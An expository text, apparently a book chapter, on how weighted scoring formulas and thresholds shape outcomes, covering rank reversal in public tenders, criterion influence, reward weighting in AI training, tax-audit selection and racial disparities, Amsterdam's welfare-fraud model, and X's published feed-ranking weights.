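With the curved formula, a cheap newcomer has the opposite effect. In *Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation*, the procurement barrister Bowsher (2015) gives an example with 60 points for price and 40 for quality, in which a bid's price earns 60m/p points.

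| | Price | Quality points | Total without bidder D | Total with bidder D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder A | 400 | 38 | 83.0 | 75.5 |
| Bidder B | 350 | 32 | 83.4 | 74.9 |
| Bidder C | 300 | 20 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Bidder D | 250 | 15 | | 75.0 |

Bidder D's low price cuts everyone else's price points by a sixth. B's lead over A on price shrinks from 6.4 points to 5.4, which no longer makes up for A's 6-point lead on quality. Here a cheap bid has made price matter less and helped the most expensive bidder, whereas in Telgen and Schotanus's example it made price matter more and helped the cheapest of the three original suppliers. A buyer is unlikely to guess which will happen without working through the formula.

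### How often rank reversal happens

Schotanus, van den Engh and colleagues (2022), in *Supplier selection with rank reversal in public tenders*, collected 303 Dutch tenders, 252 of them from one large office that buys for six ministries. For each of the 211 tenders that used a single relative formula for price, they calculated whether a fictional losing bid could have changed the winner.

It could have done so in 19 of the 100 tenders that had no minimum quality score and in 9 of the 111 that had one. In 75 of the 211 tenders, reversal was impossible because the winner had both the best price and the best quality. Reversals were most common where price had a weight of 20 to 60 per cent, and there were none in the 15 tenders where its weight was higher.

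These figures are for results that could have changed, not results that did. On average, the fictional price needed to change a result was 42 per cent below the lowest real one, and a real buyer might have queried or rejected a bid that low.

The researchers also tested the effect of removing the cheapest bid. Under a curved formula, this changed the winner in about one tender in 40. In simulated tenders with a curved formula, it changed the winner in 2.1 per cent of cases with three bids and 4.8 per cent with eight, but the rate was close to zero when all the prices were similar.

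Buyers who use relative formulas often say that rank reversal is a theoretical problem or won't affect their tender, and Stilger and colleagues largely agree. They took 315 tenders with at least three bids, removed one bid at a time and recalculated the result with 22 relative formulas. When they removed the winner, the runner-up failed to take first place in fewer than 5 per cent of tenders under 18 of the formulas, and in 10 per cent under the worst. Stilger and colleagues consider the practical risk very low because buyers seldom disqualify a bid after announcing the result.

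Removing one supplier can change the order of the others. Stilger and colleagues describe a Dutch municipality that ranked suppliers A, B and C in that order, then rejected A because its product lacked a promised feature. When the municipality recalculated the scores without A, the contract went to C rather than B. B sued and lost. On appeal, the court again accepted the formula because every supplier had known about it, but held that the municipality should have made clear what it would do if a supplier dropped out.

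Schotanus and colleagues answer the buyers that the number of bids that come and go after the event is irrelevant, because the winner of a susceptible tender depends partly on whether some uncompetitive firm decided to bid. Their argument is the better one if the question is whether the ranking follows the buyer's priorities, because under a relative formula the lowest bid helps to set the value of a week in every tender, including those where the winner stays the same. The buyers' defence is also weaker for software that ranks a live catalogue, where offers constantly appear and disappear.

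Buyers still have a reason to use relative formulas when they don't know what things cost. Of the 14 absolute formulas that Stilger and colleagues studied, 10 need extra information, such as a reference price or a price range, and a bad guess distorts the result. Schotanus and colleagues allow for exceptions when the buyer knows little about market prices.

Official policy on relative scoring varies. Portugal bans it in public tenders, while South Africa requires it for price when a contract depends on several criteria. The UK government's *Bid evaluation guidance note* (2021) required departments to have a specific, approved business reason for using it, and the government's later *Assessing Competitive Tenders* warns that it may reduce value for money. The Dutch buying office that supplied most of the 303 tenders now uses relative formulas only in exceptional cases.

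Northern Ireland's Department of Finance (2026), in *Sourcing Toolkit Section 3*, advises buyers to test a formula on dummy tenders, including very cheap ones, before publishing it. It also suggests dividing each bid's price by its quality score and choosing the lowest result. A bid's result then doesn't depend on the other bids, but the formula still sets a trade-off between price and quality. A bid of £80 with 40 quality points ties with one of £100 with 50, because both cost £2 a point, though a buyer may have good reasons to prefer one of them.

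### Thirty-eight formulas

Buyers use many more than these four formulas. Stilger and colleagues found 38 in the literature and in practice, and applied the 27 that needed no extra information to 382 real tenders from 2011 and 2012. Depending on the pair, two formulas gave the same winner in 62 to 100 per cent of the tenders and the same complete ranking in 20 to 100 per cent.

The choice of formula therefore makes no difference in most tenders, often because one bid is clearly the best. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) similarly concludes that when the indicators in a country ranking mostly rise and fall together and the ranking is stable, the way of combining them matters less and the simplest transparent method will do. The formula matters more when one supplier is cheaper and another offers better quality, which is also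 when a buyer most needs help with the decision.

One of the real tenders shows how much the formulas can differ. The cheaper bid had a price of 1.97 and a quality score of 29 out of 100. The other had a price of 2.05, which is 4 per cent higher, and a quality score of 75. Under the curved formula that Bowsher criticises, the cheaper bid wins only if price has a weight above 92 per cent. Another formula gives full points to the lowest price, none to the highest, and a proportional number to prices in between. Under this formula, the cheaper bid wins with a weight of only 32 per cent on price, because when there are only two bids, the more expensive bid always gets zero for price, whether it costs 4 per cent more or four times as much.

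A formula can also reward the same achievement differently from one supplier to the next. Stilger and colleagues describe a simplified tender for office copiers with a weight of 70 per cent on price and 10 per cent each on technical capacity, service and social responsibility. The price formula is again the lowest price divided by the supplier's price. These four bids get exactly the same score:

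| Price | Quality criteria met | Extra paid for the last one |
|---|---|---|
| €180,000 | None | |
| €210,000 | One | €30,000 |
| €252,000 | Two | €42,000 |
| €315,000 | Three | €63,000 |

The three criteria have equal weights, but the buyer pays more than twice as much for whichever comes last. A buyer might want that if only a complete package is useful, but Stilger and colleagues think most buyers don't realise they have chosen it. The researchers prefer formulas with a constant exchange rate.

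This formula also offers limited protection against a very high price. A bid can't score less than zero for price, so when price counts for 20 points, a supplier that is more than 20 points ahead on quality wins at any price. Stilger and colleagues set the weight of quality to 80 per cent in all 382 tenders and multiplied the winner's price by 50. The winner still came first in about 10 per cent of the tenders under this formula, and in 76 per cent under a formula based on the average price.

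### Weight and influence

A criterion's effect on the result depends on both its weight and how far apart the suppliers score on it. Many people wrongly assume that a criterion with a 30 per cent weight decides 30 per cent of the result. As the first chapter noted, a criterion on which all suppliers score alike can't separate them, whatever its weight. In Telgen and Schotanus's first formula, price can earn up to 40 points, but the score reaches zero only at €20,000. The three actual prices are close together on that scale, so their scores differ by only 1.1 points, while the delivery scores differ by 5.

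In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli propose measuring a criterion's influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905. Let S be the total score and x the points on one criterion. Then

η² = Var(E[S | x]) / Var(S)

To calculate it, one groups the suppliers by their points on the criterion, averages the total scores in each group, and divides the variance of those averages (their average squared distance from the mean) by the variance of all the total scores. The result is the share by which the variance of the total would fall, on average, if every supplier had the same points on that criterion.

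For a weighted sum of two unrelated criteria, the formula becomes

η₁² = w₁²σ₁² / (w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the points, a measure of how far apart the suppliers are. Suppose price has a weight of 30 per cent and delivery 70 per cent, and each is scored from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

| Spread of price points (σ₁) | Spread of delivery points (σ₂) | Price's influence |
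|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 16% |
| 5 | 20 | 1% |

In the first row, w₁²σ₁² is 0.09 × 400 = 36 and w₂²σ₂² is 0.49 × 25 = 12.25, so price accounts for 36/48.25 of the variance. The weight on price is 30 per cent in all three rows.

In the middle row, where the spreads are equal, a weight of 30 per cent gives an influence of only 16 per cent because the measure squares the weights. This squaring causes part of any gap between weights and influence. In the first row, however, price would outweigh delivery even without squaring, contributing 0.3 × 20 = 6 against 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

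Criteria can also gain influence by correlating with one another. *Ratings and rankings* gives the example of a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration, with equal weights and equal spreads. If teaching and administration scores have a correlation of 0.7 and publications are unrelated to either, η² is 0.66 for teaching and 0.23 for publications. People who do well in teaching tend to score well in administration too, so a researcher could fairly complain that publications count for about a third as much as teaching. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) says more generally that criteria which correlate strongly with the others have more influence than their weights suggest, even when the spreads are equal. A buyer who scores suppliers separately on "experience" and "references" may be counting much the same thing twice.

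The mismatch also appears in published rankings. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education Supplement* table of universities, the ratio of teachers to students was meant to represent teaching and had a weight of 20 per cent. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli rescaled the six values of η² to add up to one and found that its influence was 9 per cent. The opinions of academics and recruiters had a combined weight of 50 per cent and a combined influence of more than 50 per cent. In the Shanghai ranking of the same year, each indicator had a weight of either 10 or 20 per cent, but their influences were all between 14 and 19 per cent. The four indicators of the 2009 Human Development Index had weights from 11 to 33 per cent but almost equal influence, because they were so strongly correlated that each put the countries in nearly the same order.

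One remedy is to calculate the weights that would give each component the desired influence. The three researchers show that, if the relationships are linear, exactly one set of weights adding up to one achieves this. For four of the five indices they tried, that set included negative weights. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index, where two components that were supposed to count equally would have needed weights of 16 and 41 per cent.

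A criterion may need a negative weight if it is correlated with another. For example, if two criteria have equal spreads and a correlation of 0.7, the second still has influence when its weight is zero, because suppliers who do well on it tend to do well on the first. Its influence is 0.7² = 0.49 of the first one's. To reduce that to a quarter, the organisation would have to set the weight below zero. The software would then deduct points for good performance, which nobody would accept in a tender.

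The same example shows a limit of the measure, since a criterion that the software ignores can appear to have considerable influence. The correlation ratio describes what distinguishes high scorers from low scorers in one group. It doesn't measure what a supplier would gain by delivering a week earlier, which depends on the exchange rate. An organisation that wants to know its own priorities needs both figures. Influence can change with every new group of bidders, but the exchange rate doesn't depend on how widely the suppliers differ unless the formula is relative.

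Other settings can change how much each criterion affects the ranking, even when the weights stay the same. Schotanus and colleagues point out that if a buyer excludes every bid scoring below 6 out of 10 for quality, the remaining bids can differ by at most 4 points on quality but still by 10 on price. The importance of price relative to quality rises by a factor of 2.5. A buyer who sets such a minimum because quality matters may therefore give price more influence over the ranking of the remaining bids.

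### The same problem in training AI models

Developers often train AI models with a weighted sum as well. They score the model's outputs on several goals, add up the weighted scores, and adjust the model to raise the total. Here too, a goal with a small weight can dominate if its scores vary widely. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on document pages with separate scores for content, tables, formulas and formatting. In one run, formatting became the largest contribution to the ranking of outputs within ten steps, the contribution of tables fell by half, and the model got worse at tables.

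The usual correction is to standardise the scores so that they all have the same spread. That didn't work for this model because some terms were penalties that stayed at zero unless something went wrong. Standardising gave these rarely applied penalties as much influence as the goals they were meant to protect.

Standardising scores can also remove the developers' priorities. In *RVPO* (2026), each answer to a medical question gets a yes or no on a list of criteria, with a weight of 1.0 for essential criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. If the software applies the weights before dividing by the standard deviation, they cancel out, because multiplying every score by 0.3 also multiplies the standard deviation by 0.3. Essential and optional criteria then count equally, even though the weights are still in the code. The researchers also tried applying the weights after standardising, which preserves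 them, but a single test run gave mixed results.

Even when weights affect the combined score, they may not determine what the model learns. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one goal is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Giving credit for the easy goal only when the model also met the hard one worked better than raising the hard goal's weight.

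### Compromises that no weights can select

Suppose that supplier 2 in Telgen and Schotanus's example had asked for €4,540 instead of €4,500. Its bid would still be an efficient compromise, meaning that no other bid is at least as good on both criteria and better on one. Supplier 1 is slower, and supplier 3 is more expensive. But supplier 2 would now beat supplier 1 only if a week were worth more than €340/3, or about €113, and it would beat supplier 3 only if a week were worth less than €210/2, or €105. No value satisfies both conditions, so with linear formulas supplier 2 can't win under any weights.

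On a chart with price on one axis and delivery time on the other, all bids with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the exchange rate determines its slope. The winner is the first bid the line touches as it moves away from the corner where price and delivery time are lowest. Supplier 2 now lies slightly farther from that corner than the straight line between suppliers 1 and 3, so the moving line always reaches one of those two first, whatever its slope. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) applies the same geometry to language models trained on several goals. Training with fixed weights can't reach compromises in a position like supplier 2's, so the paper proposes changing the weights throughout training.

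Supplier 2 can win under other rules. If the buyer uses the absolute curved formula and gives price 28 points instead of 40, the totals are 53.2, 53.5 and 53.3, so supplier 2 comes first. Supplier 2 also wins if the buyer makes delivery within 16 weeks a constraint and chooses the cheapest bid that meets it.

Whether the weighted sum excludes a useful option depends on how often the buyer orders. A buyer who needs the part every month could place 40 per cent of the orders with supplier 1 and 60 per cent with supplier 3, for an average of 15 weeks and €4,530, which is €10 less than supplier 2's bid for the same delivery time. Splitting orders isn't possible for someone who needs the part only once, and that buyer may have good reasons to prefer supplier 2's bid of 15 weeks and €4,540.

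## How does a threshold decide what counts as an exception?

Much business software scores invoices, payments or benefit claims one at a time and sends those that score above a threshold to a person for checking. Staff often call these cases exceptions, which suggests that something is wrong with them. But the same invoice can be an exception at one company and routine at another, because the right threshold depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

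### The price of a false alarm

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that an invoice is faulty. Let cFP be the cost of a false alarm (holding up a correct invoice) and cFN the cost of a miss (paying a faulty one), and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the company flags the invoice, the alarm is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)cFP. If it pays without checking, the expected cost is p·cFN. Flagging is at least as good when

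(1 − p)cFP ≤ p·cFN

which rearranges to

p ≥ cFP / (cFP + cFN)

The right-hand side is the threshold. Calling it t, the ratio of the two costs is cFN/cFP = (1 − t)/t. A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats the two errors as equally bad, and a threshold of 0.1 treats a miss as nine times worse. Many programs use 0.5 unless somebody changes it. (A later chapter covers the philosophical argument that starts from such costs.)

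In this invented example, a company receives 10,000 invoices a week, each from a different supplier, and 345 of them are faulty. The model gives 100 invoices an 80 per cent probability of being faulty, 200 a probability of 40 per cent, 600 15 per cent, 1,100 5 per cent and the other 8,000 0.5 per cent. These probabilities are accurate, so 80 of the 100 invoices in the 80 per cent group are faulty, and so on.

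| Threshold | False alarms that one miss is worth | Flags | Misses | Suppliers wrongly delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 265 | 20 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 300 | 185 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 900 | 95 | 650 |
| 0.02 | 49 | 2,000 | 40 | 1,695 |

Every row uses the same model. A vendor who advertises accuracy will prefer the first row, where the software classifies 97 per cent of invoices correctly, to the third, where it classifies 93 per cent correctly. But accuracy counts every error equally, so choosing a threshold for its accuracy means assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

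The company could try to work out the costs instead. If a miss loses it €450 on average and a false alarm takes €50 of a clerk's time, the threshold is 50/(50 + 450) = 0.1. (Clerks also spend time on invoices that are faulty, and the company can subtract that cost from the cost of a miss.) This calculation leaves out the supplier, who has to wait for the money. If the wait costs the supplier €100 and the company counts that too, a false alarm costs €150 and the threshold rises to 150/(150 + 450) = 0.25. The number of wrongly delayed suppliers falls from 650 to 140. Whether to count the supplier's €100 is a value judgement, and it affects 510 suppliers a week.

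Assigning the same cost to every missed error also treats a €100 error and a €20,000 error as equally serious. An invoice with a 60 per cent chance of a €100 error has an expected loss of €60, while one with a 5 per cent chance of a €20,000 error has an expected loss of €1,000. A probability threshold of 0.1 flags only the first invoice.

### When staffing or rarity sets the line

Many teams never choose a threshold. If the invoice team can review only 200 cases a week, it sorts them by score and starts with the highest. In a normal week it reviews all the invoices scored at 80 per cent and half of those at 40 per cent, so the threshold is in effect 40 per cent. If the number of invoices doubles at the end of the year, the 80 per cent group fills the week and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. In a quiet week, with half the usual number, the team reaches some invoices at 15 per cent. The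 same invoice from the same supplier might therefore wait for payment in a quiet week but not in a busy one.

Under the formula, a threshold of 0.8 implies that a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss. The manager may not believe this and may simply have too few clerks. That is a fair defence of the manager, but whoever decided how many clerks to employ also determined how many faulty invoices the company pays. The manager has less of an excuse in a quiet week, when the team does not have to fill its 200 places with invoices that are probably correct.

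The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), plans many of its audits in a similar way. According to *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, planners use a model to calculate how many audits of each type to run with the available staff hours. They can set it to favour a low share of fruitless audits, a short audit time, a high response rate or, as they have done in recent years, the money recovered.

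An anomaly detector sets a priority without estimating the probability of a fault. It learns what past cases usually look like and flags cases that look different. In the simplest version, it flags case x if f(x) < ε, where f(x) is how common such cases were in past data and ε is a small number that somebody chose. This can be useful when a company has no records of confirmed faults or worries about a fraud that nobody has tried before, although f(x) measures only how rare a case is.

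Suppose that 100 of 10,000 invoices come from foreign suppliers and that 2 per cent of invoices are faulty in both groups. A detector that flags the rarest 1 per cent could pick out exactly those 100. It would find 2 faulty invoices, delay 98 correct ones and miss 198 faulty invoices from domestic firms. Checking 100 invoices at random would find as many faulty invoices on average, but the delays would be spread across all suppliers. Foreign suppliers are rare only because the company has seldom bought abroad, and if slow payment drives them away, they will stay rare.

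### Large errors or likely errors

Tax audits offer unusually good evidence on how these choices work in practice, because the IRS audits some people at random. Researchers can use these random audits to see whom a different rule would have caught, which they can't do with ordinary audit records because those cover only people who already looked suspicious.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used about 72,000 random tax audits from 2010 to 2014 to compare ways of choosing whom to audit. Each model scored the returns, and the researchers selected the top 0.644 per cent, the average audit rate in those years, so the budget set the threshold. They counted a return as wrong if it understated the tax due by more than $200, and called an audit fruitless if it found less than that.

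| What the model predicts | Unpaid tax found per year | Fruitless audits | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the return is wrong (older, simpler method) | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Whether the return is wrong (modern method) | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| How much tax is unpaid (modern method) | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |

The modern model in the second row was very good at avoiding fruitless audits, but it found half as much money as the older one and audited nobody in the top fifth of incomes. High earners had the largest average error and the highest share of wrong returns, but errors on low and middle incomes ranked highest because they were easier to predict with confidence. Predicting the size of the error moved audits towards high earners and more than tripled the money found, but almost one in four people audited had made either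 no error or one of less than $200.

Black and colleagues also tried to correct the modern model in the second row with standard fairness constraints. One of these, requiring equal error rates across income groups, reduced the money found to $0.53 billion. Changing what the model predicted produced a much closer match to the true pattern of unpaid tax.

The result changed again when the researchers limited the cost of the audits instead of their number. Under a $125 million budget and a rule of picking the highest return per dollar, nearly all audits fell on people with low incomes, even when the model predicted amounts. An audit in the top tenth of incomes could cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, which the IRS does by post. Audits chosen under this rule found an estimated $21.1 billion, so an agency that cares only about revenue has a real argument for the rule. The Congressional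 Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* cites an estimate that an hour of auditing brings in about as much from claimants of a tax credit for low earners as from people with incomes of $5 million to $10 million.

These audits are cheap partly because, when someone doesn't answer its letter, the IRS generally refuses the credit and counts the audit as successful. The GAO found that 25 to 36 per cent of audits from the main selection system ended this way between 2017 and 2022. IRS officials told the GAO that past research didn't suggest that many of these people were entitled to the credit, but accepted that some probably were. A model that learns from these results can get better at finding people who don't reply to letters, while its recorded rate of false alarms falls.

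### The race gap in tax audits

The credit is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which tops up the earnings of low- and middle-income workers, even those who owe no tax. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines how the IRS chose whom to audit among EITC claimants and among taxpayers in general. The study used about 148 million tax returns for 2014, records of some 780,000 ordinary audits, and the same set of random audits.

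The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated the probability b that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then estimated the gap in audit rates in two ways. First, they calculated average audit rates, counting each person as Black with weight b and as non-Black with weight 1 − b. This tends to understate the gap because it misses any difference between Black and non-Black people with the same b. Second, they fitted a straight line relating audits to b. This tends to overstate the gap if people with distinctively Black names or neighbourhoods are also poorer and so more likely to be audited. The true gap should lie between the two estimates. The researchers checked this on about 2.5 million taxpayers whose self-reported race appeared in North Carolina's voter records.

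"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" reports that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), and claimants are audited more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap in the paper's main breakdown. Most of the gap arose among EITC claimants, where Black taxpayers were audited at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. A computer selected most of these claimants' returns for audit without using race.

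The researchers then asked whom the IRS would have audited if it had pursued other aims but still audited 1.45 per cent of claimants. The table uses the first, more cautious method.

| How the returns were selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
| Actual selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Most predicted unpaid tax, from any source | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Most predicted credits wrongly claimed | 2.84% | 1.09% |

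Designing the model to find wrongly claimed credits almost reproduced the actual audit gap, while designing it to find unpaid tax reversed the gap. The IRS keeps its method confidential, but official documents describe the main selection programme as a search for people who aren't eligible for credits. As with the hospital software in an earlier chapter, who ranked highest depended largely on what the model was built to find.

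The two aims lead to different kinds of error. The largest amounts of unpaid tax come from business owners who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the EITC, and these people are disproportionately non-Black. Wrongly claimed credits often involve a child who doesn't meet the rules on residence or relationship. These errors are more common on Black claimants' returns, and the researchers suggest this is partly because a rule stops people from claiming an unmarried partner's child.

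A preference for surer cases can't explain the difference between these two aims, because both would have led to similar rates of fruitless audits, meaning those that found less than $100. The rate was about 10 per cent for audits aimed at unpaid tax and about 11 per cent for those aimed at credits. The average audit would have found $10,164 under the first aim and $5,952 under the second. The researchers also tested models designed to minimise fruitless audits. This raised the share of Black claimants when the models targeted unpaid tax of any kind, but lowered it when they targeted only wrongly claimed credits.

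Cost is a better defence of the actual policy. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS about $370, against $23 for other claimants, so the change would have raised the cost of these audits nearly tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS would probably have had to run fewer audits at first. They also trace the focus on the EITC to a 1997 political deal in which Congress kept funding the credit in return for stricter enforcement. The priority was therefore partly public, but its effect on Black claimants was not.

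Inaccurate predictions made the gap larger. If the IRS had known exactly who had wrongly claimed the most in credits, it would have audited 2.31 per cent of Black claimants and 1.23 per cent of others. One likely cause is missing data. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a child belongs to the person claiming, but the father was missing for 53.6 per cent of children on Black claimants' returns, compared with 36.9 per cent on others'. Without that record, it is harder to confirm that a man is the child's father, even when he is entitled to the credit.

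### What the tax authority changed

IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel wrote to the Senate Finance Committee that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. In a further letter in September, the IRS (2023) said its own research had confirmed the general result. It promised far fewer postal audits of the EITC and similar credits, and said it had changed how its risk score used information about where children live. It also announced trials of two new ways of selecting returns.

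A later review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), reports that the division responsible started 86,521 EITC audits that year, down from 183,607 the year before. Planned staffing for these audits fell from the equivalent of 926 full-time employees to 380. The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and filled in many of the missing records on parents, though fathers' details were still missing more often for Black and Hispanic families. One of the trials used machine learning to find people who weren't eligible for credits, and the other looked for false business expenses.

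Auditing fewer claimants can narrow the overall race gap even if the selection among them stays the same, because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often. The Congressional Research Service describes preliminary research suggesting that auditing claimants and non-claimants at the same rate would narrow the gap as much as auditing Black and non-Black claimants at the same rate. But the IRS would still have to decide what to look for in the remaining audits.

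By May 2025 the IRS had no results showing whether the new selection was fairer, and it had set no target for reducing the gap. Officials told TIGTA that people with similar levels of noncompliance should face a similar risk of an audit. This standard is ambiguous because "level" could mean the probability of an error, the amount of unpaid tax or the amount of credit wrongly claimed, and the studies show that these definitions lead to very different audits. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selection every year.

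### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

Amsterdam tried to deal with such problems before putting its system into use. Its model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and sent those above 0.56 to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, call the applicant to a meeting or visit the applicant's home. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations, have a higher share of them end in rejection, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the journalists obtained the model and had the city run their tests on its data.

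The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnic background. It could still treat groups differently, but how differently depended on the measure. These are the results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
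| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, and Dutch applicants did worse on the last. The figures imply that 60 per cent of non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of Dutch ones deserved investigation. When these rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The rates are also open to doubt because they are based on officials' judgements, which the city admitted were partly subjective.

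The city chose to equalise the second measure, so that each group would carry the same burden of mistaken investigations. It argued that the last measure had more to do with efficient predictions than with harm to applicants. To correct the model, the city gave less weight in training to past cases of non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who hadn't, and did the opposite for Western applicants. In the test data, applicants with a non-Western nationality had been almost twice as likely as Western ones to be wrongly flagged. After the correction, that difference nearly disappeared, but the gap between parents and non-parents, which the city hadn't tried to correct, grew.

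From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be. The number of investigations rose, while the share that found a problem barely changed. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the system.

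Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, and the formula helps to show why. If the scores are read as real probabilities, a threshold of 0.56 treats a false alarm as slightly worse than a miss. But more than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, whereas the city's staff had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. If 7 per cent was roughly the true share, and the cases were otherwise similar, a score of 0.56 corresponded to a real probability of only about 9 per cent. Because the city wanted fewer investigations, it was strange to choose a threshold that treated a miss as about ten times worse than a false alarm.

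Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the reversed bias was harder to explain and might have remained. Some critics thought the decision to score applicants at all mattered more than where the city put the threshold. In an article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, the digital-rights advocate de Zwart saw a risk to welfare recipients' rights that no technical adjustment could remove.

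## What do online platforms' rankings aim at?

The tax authority and the city of Amsterdam ranked people for their own inspectors. An online platform ranks posts, products or hotels for its users, but sellers, advertisers and the platform itself also gain or lose from the ranking. A platform's weights therefore set priorities between groups of people as well as between goals.

### What a like is worth

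A social media feed usually starts with predictions. For each post that a user might see, a model estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

Here P₁ is the probability of the first action and w₁ is its weight. X, formerly called Twitter, described its main feed in these terms when it published part of the code in January 2026.

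X has since published the weights too. The table shows some of their values in early December 2026, as listed in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release of the code with the help of the language model Claude.

| Predicted action | Weight | Value in likes |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the post | 0.708 | 1 |
| Clicking on it | 0.274 | 0.4 |
| Bookmarking it | 0 | 0 |
| Sending it to a friend in a private message | 5 | 7 |
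| Copying its link | 20 | 28 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −44 |
| Choosing "not interested" | −55.72 | −79 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −83 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −331 |

Suppose a user has a 20 per cent chance of liking a holiday photo, a 0.1 per cent chance of copying its link and a 0.2 per cent chance of choosing "not interested" (all probabilities here are invented). On those three actions, the photo scores 0.1416 + 0.0200 − 0.1114 = 0.0502. For a news story, the chances are 5, 1 and 0.3 per cent, so it scores 0.0354 + 0.2000 − 0.1672 = 0.0682. The story ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like the photo. If the story's predicted chance of "not interested" were 0.4 per cent instead of 0.3, its score would fall to 0.0125 and the photo would rank first.

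The weights change often. According to Mick, "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, with three other values in between. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reported that copying a link was worth 40 likes in August, compared with 28 in December. The priorities were different again in 2023, when Twitter first released code. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* reports that a like then counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as 75. Someone who kept posting the same kind of thing could have gained or lost readers because the weights changed.

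### What X discloses

The 2023 release of X's algorithm lacked key parameters and the data. The January 2026 release also disappointed researchers, who told Engadget that it wasn't transparent enough for them to understand how X works (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026). The August 2026 release added the working weights and the rules for filtering posts, and was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one, according to Global Dating Insights' *X Opens More of Its Ranking Algorithm Code to The Public*. X also introduced a tool that tells frequent posters whether it has labelled their account or posts, Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports.

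X now labels posts that fish for replies, and its code describes a rule that gives such posts no points for predicted replies. But Mick found that the last switch for this rule isn't in the public code, and could only guess that it was on. Outsiders also need to know whether X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Elon Musk promised in July 2026 to invite independent reviewers to check this.

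Platforms have a legitimate reason to withhold some details. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns that people can use published weights to game the ranking. Mick's list of values comes with advice on what to post.

### How much the price counts

A marketplace has to decide how much a low price should help an offer. Franck and Peitz (2026), in *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, use a simple scoring rule:

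s = v − αp

Here v is the platform's estimate of what the product is worth to this user, p is its price, and α is the weight on price. The platform ignores price when α is 0, and when α is 1 it ranks offers by what the user gains after paying.

The choice of α also implies a view about whose gain matters. Suppose the platform ranks offers by λ(v − p) + (1 − λ)(p − c), where c is the seller's cost, λ is the weight on the buyer's gain and 1 − λ is the weight on the seller's. If all sellers have the same cost, collecting the terms in p and dividing by λ gives the first rule with α = 2 − 1/λ. If only the buyer's gain counts, α = 1. If both gains count equally, α = 0, because a higher price just moves money from the buyer to the seller. If the seller's gain counts for more than the buyer's, α is negative and a higher price moves an offer up the list.

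In an invented example, one pair of headphones is worth €50 to a user and costs €40, and another is worth €45 and costs €30. The cheaper pair ranks first only if α is above 0.5, which means λ is above two thirds. The platform must then value a euro for the buyer more than twice as highly as a euro for the seller.

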